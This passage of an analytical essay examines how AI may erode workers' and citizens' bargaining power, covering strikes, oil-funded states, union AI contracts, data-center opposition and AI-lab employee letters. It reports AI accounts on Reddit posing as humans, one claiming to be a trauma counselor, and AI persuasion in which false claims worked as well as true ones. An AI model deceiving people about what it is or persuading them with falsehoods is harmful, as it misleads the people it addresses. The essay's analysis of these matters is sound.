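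The company is in the same position if AI can do none of the work but only 200 of the handlers strike, and the others keep working because they barely know the strikers. If AI can do 80 percent of the work and only 200 handlers strike, the company loses $40,000 a day and could hold out for 250 days.

Workers need both structural power, which comes from their place in the economy, and associational power, which comes from organizing. German unions still had millions of members in 1932, when mass unemployment kept them from striking. Uber drivers have the opposite problem. They could stop the service in their city by logging off together, but on an ordinary day none of them knows who else would.

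Automation can also strengthen the workers who remain. If an insurer can't pay a claim until one of 50 employees approves it, those 50 can stop the whole company by striking, much as strikers at a few plants in Flint stopped General Motors. They keep this power only until the company trusts AI to approve claims.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. In a strike, such a team might be a few managers using AI assistants to run an office that once needed hundreds of staff.

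### Oil money and police

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. If people pay no taxes, they take less interest in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong, at least for Saudi Arabia, a rich country that has long spent oil money on jobs and benefits for its citizens. If the comparison holds, people in an AI-funded state could live comfortably and still have little say in government.

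Oil states differ, however. Norway already had strong unions and parties when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. This suggests that organizations formed before the money arrives can protect people's influence, though Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily. In Iran, oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978 and cut production by more than half, which helped to bring down the Shah. Although his government relied little on taxes, it needed the oil workers. A state funded by AI would depend on the people who ran its data centers and power stations, unless AI ran those too.

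Rulers have also needed people to enforce their orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, after church prayers for peace. The police and soldiers held back, and the government fell within weeks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human security forces can refuse orders, and that states could replace many of them with AI. Protesters could then have the support of a church, leaders and a large crowd, but face no soldiers who might refuse orders.

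### AI as an organizer's tool

AI also reduces the time and money organizers spend on many routine tasks. A union at a meatpacking plant where workers speak a dozen languages can translate a leaflet in seconds. A tenants' group without a lawyer can get help drafting a complaint.

AI may even be better than people at asking for support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants chatted by text with AI or a canvasser, or had a conversation unrelated to giving, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

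About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid survey volunteers, and the canvassers had to type to strangers. A phone call from a friend might have worked better than either.

In the same team's experiments on political opinions, AI seemed to be more persuasive than people because it made more factual claims than a person could type. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than champion debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. A union that recruits this way risks losing new members' trust when they find out that some of the claims were false.

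Money raised with AI may also help professional advocacy groups more than union locals. An advocacy group can spend the money on staff and have little contact with its supporters. A local needs members who will turn up for each other, and a recruit persuaded by a chatbot still doesn't know any of them.

AI may be more useful for helping large groups agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their co-authors had an AI system draft statements that small groups of British people with different opinions could accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Such a system could have helped the protesters in Gezi Park agree on an answer to Erdoğan's offer, but it couldn't have made those who disagreed go home.

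### Who else has the tools

Employers and governments can use the same AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They also warn that the richest actors may get the best systems first, and that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models can be used to promote. A union that organized through a chatbot would rely on a company that might not want it to win, as Russian protesters relied on the social network VK.

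AI can also pose as a human member. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in a debating community on Reddit. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and one claimed to be a trauma counselor. Members learned that the accounts were AI only after the researchers told the moderators.

Suppose 60 people in a workplace chat promise to strike, and a coworker will join if she expects at least 50 others. If she thinks 20 of the accounts might be fakes run by the company, she counts on only 40 people and stays at work, even if every account is real. But fake accounts are a problem mainly for groups that meet online, and they would make a union hall or a congregation more valuable, because people there can see who is making the promise.

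Surveillance also takes fewer people than it used to. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Amazon's staff could already follow dozens of workers' Facebook groups, and a language model could read every post in thousands of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with good enough AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Organizers can avoid some of this by meeting in person, but that slows them down, and their phones can still be tracked.

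### Hollywood's contracts

Old unions with leverage have made the clearest gains on AI so far. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for nearly five months and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for almost four. The writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and makes studios tell them when material they are given was generated by AI.

Both unions signed four-year contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers kept the 2023 rules. The studios also agreed to inform the guild and negotiate with it if they use writers' work to train commercial AI systems, but they did not promise to pay for that use, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* reports that 90.4 percent of the 4,738 members who voted approved the contract.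 By then, the guild's own West Coast staff had been on strike against it for two months, partly over AI protections.

Writers were in a weaker position than in 2023 because there was less work. In *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), John August, who helped lead the negotiations, said members' first reaction was relief that they wouldn't have to strike "in the midst of this contraction." Payments into the guild's health fund had also fallen because fewer writers were working. From 2027, members will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for coverage, up from $46,759. Health insurance is a selective incentive, so a shrinking industry can weaken the guild's hold on its members as well as its threat to strike. AI probably isn't the main cause of the contraction, since streaming companies had been cutting back for years, but replacing writers with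 AI would have the same effect on the guild.

Union leaders told the Associated Press that the actors' contract protects members against synthetic performers. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90 percent of votes were in favor, but that only about 19 percent of eligible members voted. The low turnout may mean that members were content, since everyone expected the deal to pass.

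Small bargaining units can also win protections against AI. About 60 members of the Writers Guild of America East at CBS News' streaming service walked out for one day over pay and other terms. Their new contract requires the company to tell the union before it introduces generative AI systems and to bargain over their effects. Anyone who loses a job to AI gets one and a half times the normal severance, according to TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails*. The higher severance makes replacing workers more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

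These contracts fit the view that groups with leverage can slow a loss of influence, but they cover a small and unusually well-organized set of workers. Nine in ten American employees belong to no union and have nobody to negotiate such terms for them.

### Local fights over data centers

AI companies need land, water, electricity and permits for data centers, and people who live near a proposed site can sometimes keep companies from getting them. In August 2025, after a homeowners' association and nearby residents sued, a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of about 2,000 acres in Prince William County for data centers because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. Homeowners' associations usually deal with matters such as fences and parking, but this one already had members, dues and a board when the rezoning was proposed.

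The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data center called Project Blue. Residents had formed a new coalition to oppose it, mainly over water. The developer kept pursuing the project outside the city.

Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted 142 local groups opposing data centers in 24 states. It estimated that between May 2024 and March 2025 opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. Some of those projects might have failed anyway. In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim (2026) wrote that by July 2026 the push for a moratorium was "going mainstream" among Democrats in Congress.

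Most of these groups care about water, noise and electricity bills, not human influence over the future. They are still evidence that people have some leverage, because in this case the AI industry depends on them. But each town can refuse only its own site, so a company that loses in one county can build in the next unless groups in both counties cooperate. The old federations were good at that kind of cooperation.

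### The letters from inside

In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter against the company's rush into AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). An existing group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, collected the signatures and asked for working groups of non-managers with a say in how the company uses AI and whether AI leads to layoffs. Signing anonymously protected the employees from managers but also kept them from seeing which coworkers had signed.

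Most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 used their names. The letter argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country can safely slow down alone. It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the letter does not ask any company to slow down now.

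Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated the letter and that people at nearly a dozen companies signed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi relays a count in which 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI, and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the count used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

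Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Olson thought small groups could overcome such problems more easily than large ones, and only a handful of companies matter here. But a company can't easily tell whether a rival is secretly training a bigger model. The letter's request for technical tools is partly a request for monitoring, like the counting of cows in the Swiss village of Törbel.

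The letter may also have worked a little like a strike vote, because an employee who had kept her worries to herself could now see that more than 1,000 people had signed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. But some of the signers were employees' bosses, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Signing it therefore took less courage than a strike would, and the signers were not resisting their employers.

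By late November 2026, the letter's signers did not have the international effort they had asked for. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe a revised bill in Congress and a California report whose proposals would let the state cap AI research run by AI and order emergency shutdowns. They don't credit the letter for either, and neither was law.

AI researchers have more structural power than almost any other workers, because their companies can't yet build new models without them. If AI research is close to being automated, as the letter claims, they would also be among the first to lose that power. So far they have barely used it. Hashim and colleagues quote a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun, which describes some Anthropic employees asking whether the company should stop training better models even if competitors continued. Amodei rejected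 the idea and told staff to stop listening to outside activists. An employee who still disagreed could resign, but without an organization she couldn't promise that others would resign too.
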